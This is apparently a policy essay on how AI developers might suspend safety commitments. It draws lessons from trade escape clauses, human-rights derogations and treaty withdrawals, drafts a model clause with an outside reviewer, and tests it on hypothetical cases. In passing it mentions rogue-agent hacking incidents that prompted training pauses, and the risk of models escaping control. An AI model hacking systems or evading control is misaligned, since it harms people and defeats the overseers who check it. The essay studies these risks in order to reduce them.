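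A joint finding would replace the 30 judgements with six, one about each developer, made by a body they all accept. At the same error rate, the chance of at least one mistake in a year would fall from 45 to 11 percent. But each mistake would now wrongly allow five companies to relax their safeguards, so the average number allowed to do so would still be 0.6 a year. A joint body therefore has to be more accurate than the individual companies. If three assessors decided by majority and each had an independent 2 percent chance of error, the yearly chance of a wrong finding about any of the six developers would be about 0.7 percent.

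Assessors who relied on the same public information would not be independent, so they would need access to the companies. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting across the industry. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. If several developers gave the same organisations this kind of access, a joint finding would be much more realistic. The joint body could also add up the suspensions in force and refuse another, which no company can do under its own clause.

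Rules can also push standards upwards. Anthropic's promise to try to match a competitor's better safeguards does this, but the errors that cause the decline in the table would weaken its effect. A company that underestimates its rival's safeguards by 10 percent will see nothing to copy until they are more than 11 percent stronger than its own. Such errors would shrink if other developers showed clearly what they are doing, and Anthropic expects its commitments to help to the extent that they do.

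Companies have a mixed record of matching their rivals' stronger safety measures. *Don't rely on a race to the top* argues that governments should also raise the minimum standard, and points out that Meta published its first safety framework 17 months after Anthropic. The gap was shorter in the summer of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, two weeks after OpenAI described a similar pause. But Anthropic was responding to incidents involving its own models, so it might have paused even if OpenAI had not.

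European transport regulation has a stronger rule, which requires new systems to be at least as safe as the state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. A rule like this makes each improvement the new minimum, but it needs a regulator who can tell which safeguards are best.

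The risk of being sued may also discourage companies from dropping safeguards in response to rivals. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that its own failure to protect him made no difference, but some courts would hold them all liable. An AI company that adopted a safeguard and then dropped it because of a rival would also struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. However, lawsuits come after the damage, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

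### The case against holding out alone

All these brakes could put a careful company at a disadvantage if others ignored them. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. The one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public, and the world might be less safe. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, also argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind. It proposes shared standards that would require developers, at each new threshold, to show that their safeguards are adequate before they continue.

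Whether the argument works depends on the kind of risk. Suppose a strict company has 30 percent of all users, and its model causes a fifth as much accidental harm per user as its rivals' models. If the harm would be 100 with every company careless, it is 0.2 × 30 + 70 = 76 with one strict company. If that company loses a third of its users to careless rivals because it is strict, the harm rises to 84, which is still less than the 100 that would result if it copied its rivals. Staying strict therefore reduces total accidental harm as long as anyone still uses the safer model, assuming that strictness doesn't increase the overall number of users.

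The argument is stronger for safeguards against biological misuse when an equally capable model without them is already easy to find. The strict company may then prevent little harm while losing money, staff and influence over regulation. But Williams and colleagues note that strict safeguards can also attract customers and talented staff, and prepare a company for future laws. It is therefore uncertain how much influence a company would lose, and its executives have an obvious interest in a high estimate.

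A company can also show restraint in small amounts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced that the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. He also proposed that the law require frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days. The difference gives a rough idea of how much longer Anthropic would be willing to wait if its rivals faced the same rule. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

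Larger steps are harder to take alone. Fudan University describes a pause that Anthropic proposed in 2026 as conditional and collective, meaning that leading developers in several countries would stop together under effective verification. This would protect a careful company from losing ground, but no pause will begin if every developer waits for the others. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, instead proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to signal seriousness to China, and then negotiating an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the work resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

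The fear of losing influence can justify some flexibility, but it doesn't limit how much. Both companies in the table could have made the same argument at each of their six moves, sincerely believing that the world was safer with the more careful company in front. A company that accepts the argument should decide in advance which safeguards it will keep even if no rival does. These should include the ones that protect its users or prevent its models from escaping control, because they reduce risk whatever its rivals do.

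## What the trade record shows, and how far it applies to AI

In theory, a limited escape clause lets parties promise more and keep their promises longer. Governments have had one in trade since 1947, so economists and political scientists can check whether governments promise more in flexible agreements or use the flexibility to take back what they promised.

### Whether flexible agreements go deeper

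Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, tested the idea on anti-dumping laws. These laws let a government tax imports that a foreign company sells at an unfairly low price, typically below what it charges at home. Kucik and Reinhardt treat anti-dumping, rather than the safeguard clause, as the main source of flexibility in the WTO. A government needs a domestic law before it can impose the duties, so they compared countries with and without one. Those with a law were significantly more likely to join the WTO, accepted tighter ceilings on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs in practice.

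A simple comparison of the two groups could mislead. A government that already intends to open its markets might pass an anti-dumping law first to calm its producers, so the law would accompany low tariffs without causing them. Countries that join the WTO may also differ from the rest in many ways. And joining may lead countries to pass the law rather than the reverse, since Kucik and Reinhardt found that countries joining the WTO were more likely to adopt one. They therefore modelled these choices together instead of treating the law as given, and still found the relationship. This makes the result more persuasive than a plain correlation, though any such correction depends on assumptions about why governments pass these laws, which cannot be fully tested with the data.

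Baccini, Dür and Elsig (2015), in *The Politics of Trade Agreement Design*, studied 587 preferential trade agreements, in which countries give each other better trade terms than they give others. They scored each agreement's depth on 48 items, such as whether it opened services to foreign companies. They also counted how many of four escape provisions it contained: a general safeguard, an exception for balance-of-payments problems, anti-dumping duties, and duties on subsidised imports. After adjusting for trade volumes, income and other differences, they found that the deepest agreements were 63 percentage points more likely than the shallowest to contain all four. The deepest agreements also gave countries about eight more years than the shallowest to phase in their tariff cuts.

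Negotiators who provided more exits also tended to restrict them more, for example by tying anti-dumping duties to the WTO's rules. This held even when Baccini and colleagues left out agreements that had no exits to restrict.

They did not test whether depth or flexibility came first. Governments may be willing to sign a deep agreement only because they can suspend parts of it. For these agreements, Baccini and colleagues think it more likely that negotiators settle the depth first, and that industries that could not block the deal then lobby to soften it. If so, the escape clauses did not make the agreements deeper and may only have weakened them.

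AI policies raise the same doubt. Anthropic's promise to pause and its escape clause appeared in the same document, and the company dropped both in February 2026. The clause may have persuaded cautious leaders to accept the promise, or they may have accepted the promise first and then wanted the clause as protection.

Evidence on individual products is mixed. Ketterer found that the European Union made significantly larger tariff cuts on products that had previously been the subject of an anti-dumping investigation. This fits the idea that temporary protection reduces an industry's resistance to permanent cuts. But Ketterer also reports that earlier studies of a wider group of countries found no such effect. *Safeguards and the Perils of Preferential Trade Agreements* cites a 2010 cross-country analysis by Meredith Crowley that gives some support to the view that safeguard measures themselves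 make larger tariff cuts possible.

### Whether governments took back what they promised

All these studies measure depth mostly by tariffs and treaty terms. A government that cuts a tariff and then imposes an anti-dumping duty on the same product may have changed little. The economist Jagdish Bhagwati called this the law of constant protection, although he thought it an implausible description of the late twentieth century as a whole. Pelc (2016), in *The Bad News*, finds some truth in it, since governments use flexibility provisions more often after they make ambitious commitments. Pelc also finds that unrestricted flexibility discourages trade even when nobody uses it, because exporters cannot be sure that today's low tariff will last.

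An AI escape clause could do similar harm even if no developer ever invokes it, because a developer that doubts its rivals will keep their safeguards has less reason to spend heavily on its own.

Jakubik and Piermartini (2019) studied how WTO members responded to sudden increases in imports between 1996 and 2011. Governments with tighter tariff ceilings were less likely to raise tariffs and more likely to use measures such as anti-dumping duties, so they replaced some tariff increases with other forms of protection. But the ceilings still restrained them. Jakubik and Piermartini estimate that governments would have been 4.5 times more likely to raise tariffs if they had been free to do so at will.

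Governments also showed more restraint than the rules required. In 2007 more than half of all tariffs were below their ceilings, so governments could have raised them without breaking any promise. *The Good News* (Pelc 2016) cites a prediction that world trade would lose $350 billion if they all did so at once. They did not, even in the recession that began in 2008. *Cooperation in Hard Times* (Davis and Pelc) suggests that governments hold back more when a crisis affects many countries than when it affects one, partly because they remember the tariff spiral of the 1930s. AI developers have no comparable memory, and their clauses allow suspension in response to a rival's actions, so a widespread problem would give them more reason to suspend.

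The trade record fits poorly with Rosendorff and Milner's theory, in which an agreement survives because a government that uses its escape clause incurs a penalty. Helfer summarises research by Pelc showing that governments took more measures under the GATT's escape clause over time, while compensation and retaliation fell until they played only a trivial role. Governments came to rely instead on proof that a measure met the conditions, and on each other's ability to challenge it. Trade cooperation therefore continued even though the penalty that the model depends on had almost disappeared. This is encouraging for AI, where nobody is in a good position to demand compensation, but only if somebody can examine the evidence for a suspension.

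### How governments got around the demanding clause

In 1980 the American car industry asked for protection under the escape clause. The International Trade Commission refused because it judged that the recession had hurt the industry more than imports had. The following spring Japan agreed to limit its car exports to the United States to 1.68 million a year, so the industry got protection despite failing the legal test.

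Economists call such an arrangement a voluntary export restraint. Bown (2002), in *Why are safeguards under the WTO so unpopular?*, explains that the higher prices compensated exporters for lost sales, so the importing country avoided retaliation.

The 1994 *Agreement on Safeguards* banned these restraints. It also made the escape clause less risky to use by often ruling out retaliation for the first three years. If the risk of retaliation had been the main obstacle, governments should have started using the clause more. According to figures Bown collected, their use of it hardly increased.

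| Period | Safeguard measures | Anti-dumping measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1994 | 150, or about 3 a year | Not counted for the whole period |
| 1987–1994 | 18 | More than 700 |
| 1995–2000 | 20, or 3 to 4 a year | 333 in the first three years alone |

Beshkar and Bond cover a longer period with a different measure. Between 1995 and 2010, governments adopted safeguards on only 0.16 percent of the product lines in their data.

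Bown gives several reasons why governments preferred anti-dumping duties. A safeguard measure normally applies to imports of a product from every country, but a government can impose anti-dumping duties on particular exporters. A government that uses the escape clause also admits that its own industry can't compete for the moment, while in an anti-dumping case it can blame foreigners. A government can also settle an anti-dumping case by having exporters promise to raise their prices. The result is much like a voluntary export restraint, which the new rules were meant to abolish.

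Governments also had little to fear from losing a dispute over a dubious anti-dumping duty. In one case, Australia settled with Switzerland over coated paper by ending its provisional duties and refunding what it had collected. Bown argues that a government could prefer an anti-dumping duty to a proper safeguard measure even when the duty was certain to provoke a formal dispute. The number of jurisdictions using anti-dumping measures rose from 12 in 1993 to 28 in 1999, according to the Cato Institute.

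Some governments needed no special measure. *Law, politics, and the true cost of protectionism* (Busch and Pelc, 2013) describes how governments often raise a tariff that is below its ceiling instead of using a procedure that other countries can review.

Governments could also escape their trade commitments by invoking an exception for national security. When Pelc wrote in 2016, they did not yet regularly use it to defend ordinary protection. In 2018 the United States cited national security to impose tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium. The European Union argued that these were really safeguard measures and retaliated without waiting for a ruling. A WTO panel rejected the security defence in December 2022, but the United States appealed to an Appellate Body that had no members to hear the case. The safeguard tariffs on steel of 2002 had lasted 21 months, whereas the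 security tariffs were still in place in 2025, when the United States raised both to 50 percent for most countries.

While the Appellate Body is not functioning, some members, including the EU and China, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined. *The commitment/flexibility tradeoff in trade agreements* links the breakdown to the history of the escape clause. Tribunals overturned many safeguard measures, and governments turned to alternatives with looser requirements. This weakened the official source of flexibility and made cooperation among large trading countries harder to sustain.

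A strict escape clause will therefore go unused if a looser exit is available. For a company, the looser exit might be an amendment, a generous reading of a test or a vague definition of risk. Suppose using the clause costs a developer $300 million and an amendment costs it $50 million in bad publicity. Reducing the cost of the clause to $100 million would not change the developer's choice, just as governments kept using anti-dumping duties after safeguard measures became less burdensome. Drafters have to make amendments harder before they reduce the cost of using the clause.

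The same history complicates Kucik and Reinhardt's finding. Deeper commitments went with the exit that had the weaker test, not with the demanding clause. Governments may promise more when they know they can get out easily. Likewise, a company might accept a stricter promise with a lenient escape clause than with a very strict one, but the public would then get less protection than the promise implied.

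### A test without trading partners

Human rights treaties resemble company safety policies more closely than trade treaties do. When a government restricts its citizens' rights, other governments lose little and seldom retaliate. Similarly, an AI company that drops a safeguard mostly endangers people who are not its business partners. A government that suspends rights in an emergency (known in law as derogation) must say which rights it is suspending. It may never suspend certain rights, such as freedom from torture.

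In *Emergency and Escape*, Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss list 586 derogations by 33 states from three major treaties, 264 of them by Peru. Their statistical analysis covers 1976 to 2007 and counts only whether a country derogated in a given year, so Peru's many notices do not distort the results. They found that a country that had derogated once was far more likely to do so again. Stable democracies with strong courts derogated most often, and even they kept derogations going for long periods if they faced extreme political violence.

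Governments that derogate may behave better or worse than those that do not, apparently depending on who can hold them to account. *Do governments mean business when they derogate?*, which covers 1981 to 2008, found that autocracies violated more rights during derogations, including rights they were forbidden to suspend. Democracies showed no significant change, so a clause with the same wording had different effects under the two kinds of government.

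The COVID-19 pandemic allows an unusually good comparison because nearly every government faced the same emergency. *Pandemic Pass?* (2024) covers 139 countries over 69 weeks. More than 100 countries declared emergencies, but only 23 formally derogated from the main global treaty on civil and political rights. Their derogations lasted 41 days on average, and almost all stated a time limit. Countries that restricted rights without derogating were more likely to discriminate, to set no time limit and to violate rights that no emergency can suspend.

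This does not show that filing a notice made governments behave well. *Pandemic Pass?* offers two explanations: the governments that derogated may have taken their obligations more seriously from the start, or the notice may have brought scrutiny that improved their conduct. Both are probably true to some extent. The difference matters for AI because a company that openly invokes its clause may already be more responsible than others. If so, requiring careless companies to file a notice would improve their conduct less than the comparison suggests. The requirement would still be useful, since outsiders could see which companies had not filed one.

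The pandemic also suggests that governments do not usually suspend commitments openly. Most governments facing an emergency acted without invoking the escape clause. This is a reason not to read too much into the fact that no AI company has formally invoked one.

### Harm that no payment can undo

A mistaken safeguard measure reduces exporters' sales and makes consumers pay more. Some of that loss is permanent, since a factory may close or a customer may not come back. But governments can remove the tariff, compensate the exporters and resume trade, so the trading system can tolerate an escape clause that occasionally allows a false claim.

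An AI catastrophe could kill people or leave a model outside human control, which no one could put right afterwards. The arithmetic of mistakes then changes. Suppose that each unjustified suspension carries a 1 percent chance of an irreversible catastrophe. After 20 of them, the chance that at least one has caused a catastrophe is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 percent.

Twenty mistaken tariffs would cost about twenty times as much as one, and governments could learn from the early ones. But the first serious mistake in AI might leave no one able to learn from it.

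A developer that wrongly waits loses money and perhaps its lead, while one that wrongly goes ahead may do irreversible harm. This seems to favour a very strict clause, or none at all. But in the emergency that Anthropic's first clause described, where a careful developer's model could help to stop an imminent catastrophe, waiting could also lead to irreversible harm.

Making a company give something up to suspend a commitment also achieves less in AI than the same requirement does in trade. It can still discourage false claims, but an honest company's suspension may impose an expected loss on the public far larger than what the company gives up. So for the worst risks, limits on what a company may suspend matter more than what it must give up in return.

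### Whether developers are playing the same game

Trading partners expect to deal with each other for decades, but an AI developer might gain a lead so large that it no longer needs its rivals' cooperation, or might expect a rival to gain such a lead.

In the earlier worked example, a party would pay up to 10.8 to stay in the agreement, and the price had to be above 3 to deter ordinary use. Now suppose that in each period one party might gain a decisive lead, which would end the game. Future cooperation is then worth less, because it may never happen.

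| Chance per period that the race is settled | Most a party would pay to stay in |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | 10.8 |
| 10 percent | 6.9 |
| 25 percent | 4.1 |
| 35 percent | Less than 3, so no price works |

These figures assume that releasing a model early does not make a party more likely to win. If it does, the temptation to break the agreement rises as well, and the clause fails sooner.

Karnofsky raises a more basic objection, which is that he does not regard the race as a coordination problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party would welcome an agreement that stopped everyone. He thinks some AI developers would not, and that if a competitor paused, they would be glad to have less competition and carry on.

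Such a developer expects to do better without an agreement than with one, so its V is not positive and no value of k satisfies the condition b < k ≤ δV. The other parties can't threaten it with the loss of cooperation it never wanted, and even a well-drafted escape clause gives it no reason to join.

Critics of Anthropic's new policy have answered part of this argument. One reply is that a leading developer could help create political will by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. Karnofsky himself allows that a pause by one company might some day be the best way to raise the alarm, but he thinks it would often be a bad move and so objects to promising it in advance. Governments can also change the incentives directly, since a developer that would rather race may prefer a common limit if the alternative is a heavy fine or a ban on selling its model.

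Two companies may also face a prisoner's dilemma while a third does not. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said publicly that they would favour shared limits, and their conduct in the summer of 2026 shows that they are willing to accept some delay. Such statements are easy to make, so they are weak evidence of what either company would sign. But they suggest that careful developers have something to gain from an agreement among themselves, with a clause that covers a reckless outsider.

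Karnofsky's objection therefore applies most strongly to the hope that developers will enforce an industry-wide agreement on each other. It applies less strongly to escape clauses themselves, because METR and the companies wrote theirs for the case in which a rival refuses to hold back. A single company's policy has no partner to enforce it, so it depends on domestic checks, as human rights treaties do.

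### How states leave arms-control treaties

If governments ever agree to limit dangerous AI, they may model the escape clauses on those in arms control treaties rather than trade agreements. A state might accept compensation for lost exports, but it is unlikely to accept compensation for a threat to its survival, or to let an international panel decide whether the threat is real.

Helfer notes that most treaties let a state withdraw without giving a reason, usually after six or twelve months' notice. Arms-control treaties, unusually, often require an explanation, but they generally let the departing state judge whether it is good enough. For example, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, a party may leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to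 the other parties and the United Nations Security Council, and describe the events.

North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In June, one day before the three-month notice period ended, it suspended its withdrawal and resumed talks with the United States. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that it owed only one more day of notice. The other parties have never formally settled whether this was valid. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

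The notice period was supposed to give other countries time to respond, and in 1993 it did. In 2003 they did not respond effectively, and North Korea kept the nuclear knowledge and equipment it had built up as a member. An AI treaty would have the same weakness. A country could train staff, collect chips and prepare a large training run as a party, then leave shortly before starting the run. AI development could also advance considerably during a three-month notice period, which is perhaps a short time to organise an international response.

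The Ottawa convention of 1997, which bans anti-personnel landmines, is closer to the competitive problem that AI developers describe. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice that they would leave it. They feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined, and decided they could no longer keep a safety rule that Russia did not accept. The convention gave them no lawful way to suspend the ban temporarily, so they left altogether.

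Under the convention, withdrawal takes effect after six months, but not while the departing country is engaged in an armed conflict. The drafters wanted the ban to hold in wartime, when a government would be most tempted to lay mines. Ukraine, already at war, could not leave, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention, although the text has no provision for this. Several other members objected. Forbidding exit when the pressure to leave is greatest may keep some governments in compliance, but it can also lead a desperate one to invent an escape clause that has no conditions.

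Drafters can also slow withdrawal with waiting periods. Huikuri credits the exit clauses of the Paris Agreement with largely muting the effect of the first US withdrawal. No country could give notice until three years after the agreement took effect, and it then had to wait another year to leave. By the time the United States was out, a new president was about to take office, and he rejoined at once. The three-year bar had expired when the United States gave notice again in January 2025, so it was out a year later.

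Investment treaties offer one way to deal with a country that leaves a treaty and keeps what it gained as a party. According to Helfer, many of them protect existing investments for another ten, fifteen or twenty years after the treaty ends. An AI treaty could similarly keep inspections and security rules in force for models a country trained, or chips it acquired, while it was a party. A government determined to cheat could still expel the inspectors, but that would break the treaty, and other governments could respond before a new training run was finished.

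The first binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, contains nothing so demanding. It opened for signature in September 2024 and deals mainly with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A party can leave on about three months' notice without giving a reason. It also does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, so a government could develop a dangerous model for military use without withdrawing or suspending its obligations.

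## A model clause for an AI safety framework, tested on four cases

Neither the Council of Europe's convention nor California's law sets out how an AI developer may suspend a safety commitment and later return to it, so a company that wants such a clause has to write its own. The draft below illustrates one possible clause and is not finished legal wording.

### The draft clause

1. The company never relaxes the security of its model weights, its safeguards against loss of control, its testing, its incident reporting, its protection of staff who raise concerns, or its listed minimum safeguards.
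2. It may relax another safeguard only if, since [date], a rival has released an equally dangerous, less protected model, or a government has issued a binding order that the company did not seek. Its own delays and rivals' valid suspensions do not count.
3. An outside reviewer must be 80 percent confident that the rival's release qualifies and that all suspensions in force would together add little risk.
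4. The reviewer gets 14 days' notice. In an emergency, it may approve a 14-day suspension within 72 hours.
5. On the first day, the company publishes what it has relaxed, why, what it no longer knows and the end date.
6. It pays 0.5 percent of its annual revenue for each month begun, to fund independent safety work.
7. The suspension ends with its trigger, or after 90 days. The reviewer may extend it once, by 90 days, if the company has restored half the protection. Afterwards the company restores the safeguard or withdraws the model.
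8. The company may not relax safeguards against the same threat for another 12 months, except once, for 30 days, if the reviewer agrees.
9. Government orders take effect at once, without payment or time limits. The reviewer checks them within 72 hours and every 90 days.
10. Weakening this framework, including this clause, requires 60 days' notice and the reviewer's finding, on the same standard of proof, that the change adds little risk. It never affects models already in training.

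### Commitments that should have no escape

If a model's weights are stolen during a lapse in security, restoring security later does not undo the theft. But protecting the weights is less useful when anyone can already download a better model, so METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) exempts a model from its security requirement if it is less capable than one whose weights are public. This exemption is better than an escape clause because it limits the promise from the start and nobody has to declare an emergency.

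Safeguards against loss of control belong on the list because a rival's carelessness does not make the company's own model safer. Testing and incident reporting belong there because the reviewer needs them to judge the added risk.

A company that wants to suspend a safeguard should not be able to suspend its protections for staff at the same time, because it has an obvious reason to keep dissenting employees quiet. Anthropic, for example, promises in its policy to protect employees from retaliation if they report suspected breaches, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

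The minimum safeguards would depend on the company. Anthropic's include filters for chemical and biological weapons requests that are at least as robust as the ones it first introduced under ASL-3.

That leaves mainly safeguards against misuse that go beyond the minimum and that a company can restore quickly. The cases below use one from METR's example framework. Before releasing a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself, the developer would have to verify the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities. The damage from a cyberattack may be permanent, but the company can at least cut off a customer's access.

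### Why these numbers

The 80 percent standard comes from comparing two mistakes. Suppose that wrongly approving a suspension does four times as much harm as wrongly refusing one. If p is the reviewer's confidence that the case is sound, it should approve only if

p × 1 ≥ (1 − p) × 4, which gives p ≥ 0.8.

The reviewer must judge the rival's model, the rival's safeguards and the added risk, and needs to be about 93 percent confident in each judgement to be 80 percent confident in all three (0.93³ ≈ 0.80). If a wrong approval were 99 times as harmful as a wrong refusal, the overall standard would rise to 99 percent, which hardly any evidence about a rival could meet. This is another reason to exclude irreversible harms from the clause.

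A company with annual revenue of $20 billion would pay $100 million a month, or about $23 million a week. In the earlier example, early release was worth $10 million a week in ordinary times and $100 million under severe pressure, so the payment would deter suspension only in ordinary times. The percentage should change if companies start suspending commitments in ordinary times, or if none can afford to suspend them in an emergency. A start-up with little revenue should pay a share of its computing budget instead.

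Suspending openly must also cost less than the expected cost of a secret breach, which in the earlier example was $800 million if discovered. A 90-day suspension would cost this company $300 million, so the chance of discovery has to exceed 37.5 percent. For a 180-day suspension, it has to exceed 75 percent. Those chances seem optimistic without a reviewer inside the company, so the payment would have to be lower.

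The 90-day limit reflects how quickly a company can improve its safeguards. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the model's release in November 2026 to make such improvements. Ninety days is about twice the length of that delay. With one extension, a suspension can last 180 days, or about six months, and METR's example framework already has developers reassess the full risk of their most capable models at least that often.

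The remaining numbers are rougher guesses.

| Number | Reason | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days' notice | Time to test a rival's public model | Better tests would allow less; a reviewer new to the company would need more |
| 72 hours in an emergency | Time for a first look at the evidence | Repeated false alarms |
| Half the protection restored before an extension | Requires progress that the reviewer can see | Some safeguards do not divide in half |
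| 12 months before reuse | Limits suspension to about a third of the time, or slightly more with the exception | More frequent real emergencies |
| 60 days for an amendment | Makes amendment much slower than suspension | Companies that routinely announce amendments early, in case they need them |

### Who could act as the outside reviewer

Companies have recently begun to let in outsiders who might do this job. In October 2026 Anthropic started giving a team from METR employee-like access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic lists what it wants from evaluators, including expertise in how tests of frontier models can go wrong and no equity in the company they evaluate.

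According to the Ukrainian article *Anthropic lets independent researchers look under the hood* (Sizov, 2026), the team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

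A month before this arrangement began, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR could not be one. METR has too few staff, some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies (as METR itself discloses), and Anthropic can revoke its authority at any time. Hiring could solve the staffing problem. Anthropic could address the personal ties by extending its existing rule that outside reviewers of its Risk Reports may not be relatives, partners or housemates of its employees.

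A company's power to dismiss its reviewer matters most for an escape clause, because the company could dismiss a reviewer that refuses a suspension. The reviewer should therefore have a fixed-term contract. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust already has to approve the choice of outside reviewers, and it could also be the only body able to end the contract early.

Funding creates a similar problem. Anthropic has also brought in the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company would prefer pooled or government funding to paying its own evaluator.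 Accenture depends less on any one AI developer than a small non-profit might, but it also helps businesses adopt AI, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the leading developers. Under the draft clause, the monthly payments should not go to the reviewer, which would otherwise earn more by approving more suspensions.

OpenAI's four outside assessors, who include METR, have less access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but pointed out that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September. Even so, METR now works with two of the leading developers, so it is unusually well placed to compare their safeguards. It would need both companies' permission to use what it learned at one in a decision about the other.

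The reviewer would need more than access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. This would suit the draft clause, which requires the company to make claims about the rival's model, the rival's safeguards and the added risk. The reviewer could test each of these claims.

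Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face breach, which began much earlier in development. METR's example framework would give outside evaluators the most capable versions of each model, versions with few safeguards, and records of the model's reasoning.

A government institute would not depend on a developer's money and could handle secret evidence. But a government may badly want a model released, and its institute might find it hard to refuse.

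An industry forum has the opposite weakness, since all its members could save money by being lenient. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Under the accord, they agreed to meet regularly to set standards and to have an outside auditor or evaluator check their controls. Those meetings would be a good place to agree on common tests, but not to decide on suspensions.

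For now, the best candidate is probably an evaluator such as METR, appointed for a fixed term, paid from pooled funds, and able to ask a government institute to help test a rival's model.

### Case one: a rival releases a dangerous model

Company A has annual revenue of $20 billion and verifies the identity of customers who want to use its model's advanced hacking abilities. A rival releases a model with similar abilities and lets anyone use them. Company A starts losing customers and asks to drop its identity check.

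The reviewer runs the same hacking tests on both models and tries to get around both companies' safeguards. After 14 days, it is 97 percent confident that the rival's model is equally dangerous and 95 percent confident that its safeguards are weaker. It is only 85 percent confident that dropping the check would add little risk, because attackers might combine the two models. Its overall confidence is

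0.97 × 0.95 × 0.85 ≈ 78 percent,

so it refuses. A then makes a narrower request. It will keep the check for customers who want to write working attacks and drop it only for those who want to search software for flaws. The reviewer's confidence on the last point rises to 92 percent, which brings the total to about 85 percent, and it approves.

A publishes its notice and pays $100 million for the first month. Forty days into the suspension, the rival introduces its own identity check. The trigger no longer exists, so A has to restore its check.

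A paid $200 million. If the suspension was worth $100 million a week, A gained about $570 million from it and was right to use the clause. At only $10 million a week, it gained $57 million and would have done better to keep its promise. A also lost two weeks waiting for the decision, though it could have asked for the emergency route.

A could cheat by proposing tests that make the rival's model look better than it is, so the reviewer should choose the tests. The rival could cheat by announcing a check that it barely enforces, to get A to restore a real one. The reviewer should therefore test the rival's new check before ending the suspension.

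The clause would also help a company that had fallen behind. If A had never finished building its identity check, the rival's release would still allow A to suspend the commitment. The added risk to the public is the same whether or not A had finished the check, although the result seems unfair. A's notice should at least state that the safeguard was late.

### Case two: a rumour proves false

Now suppose A hears a rumour that a rival is about to release such a model. The clause does not yet let A suspend its safeguard, because the rival has not released the model. Waiting does A little harm, since it can apply on the day of the release and may have an answer within 72 hours. Waiting also keeps the safeguard in place if the rumour turns out to be false.

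In a harder version, the evidence of a release is convincing but false. Screenshots appear to show the rival's model helping an anonymous customer break into a bank, and the reviewer approves an emergency suspension. On the ninth day, the reviewer discovers that the screenshots are fake. A restores the check, verifies everyone who signed up during the suspension and publishes a correction.

A has paid $100 million for nine days. It also cannot relax its safeguards against cyberattacks again for the next 12 months, apart from one 30-day exception. That is harsh if A was honest, and a fairer clause might shorten the wait after a genuine mistake. But A might have planted the rumour itself. Two weeks without the check could be worth $200 million under severe pressure, so the payment alone would not deter A. A competitor could also spread the rumour to embarrass A or waste its money.

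The correction should stay easy to find so that outsiders can see how often a company raises false alarms. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording and target date of goals that the company has completed or substantially changed. A register of suspensions could use a similar format to show what a company first believed and when it learned it was wrong.

### Case three: the company's own safeguards are late

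A has finished a model but not its identity check, and no rival has released anything comparable. The clause does not allow a suspension. A can release the model without its advanced hacking abilities, or wait.

Anthropic faced something like this in November 2026 and chose to delay the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. According to Johnson, its chief executive said he might extend the six-week delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. On the figures used here, six weeks would cost A $60 million in ordinary times and $600 million under severe pressure.

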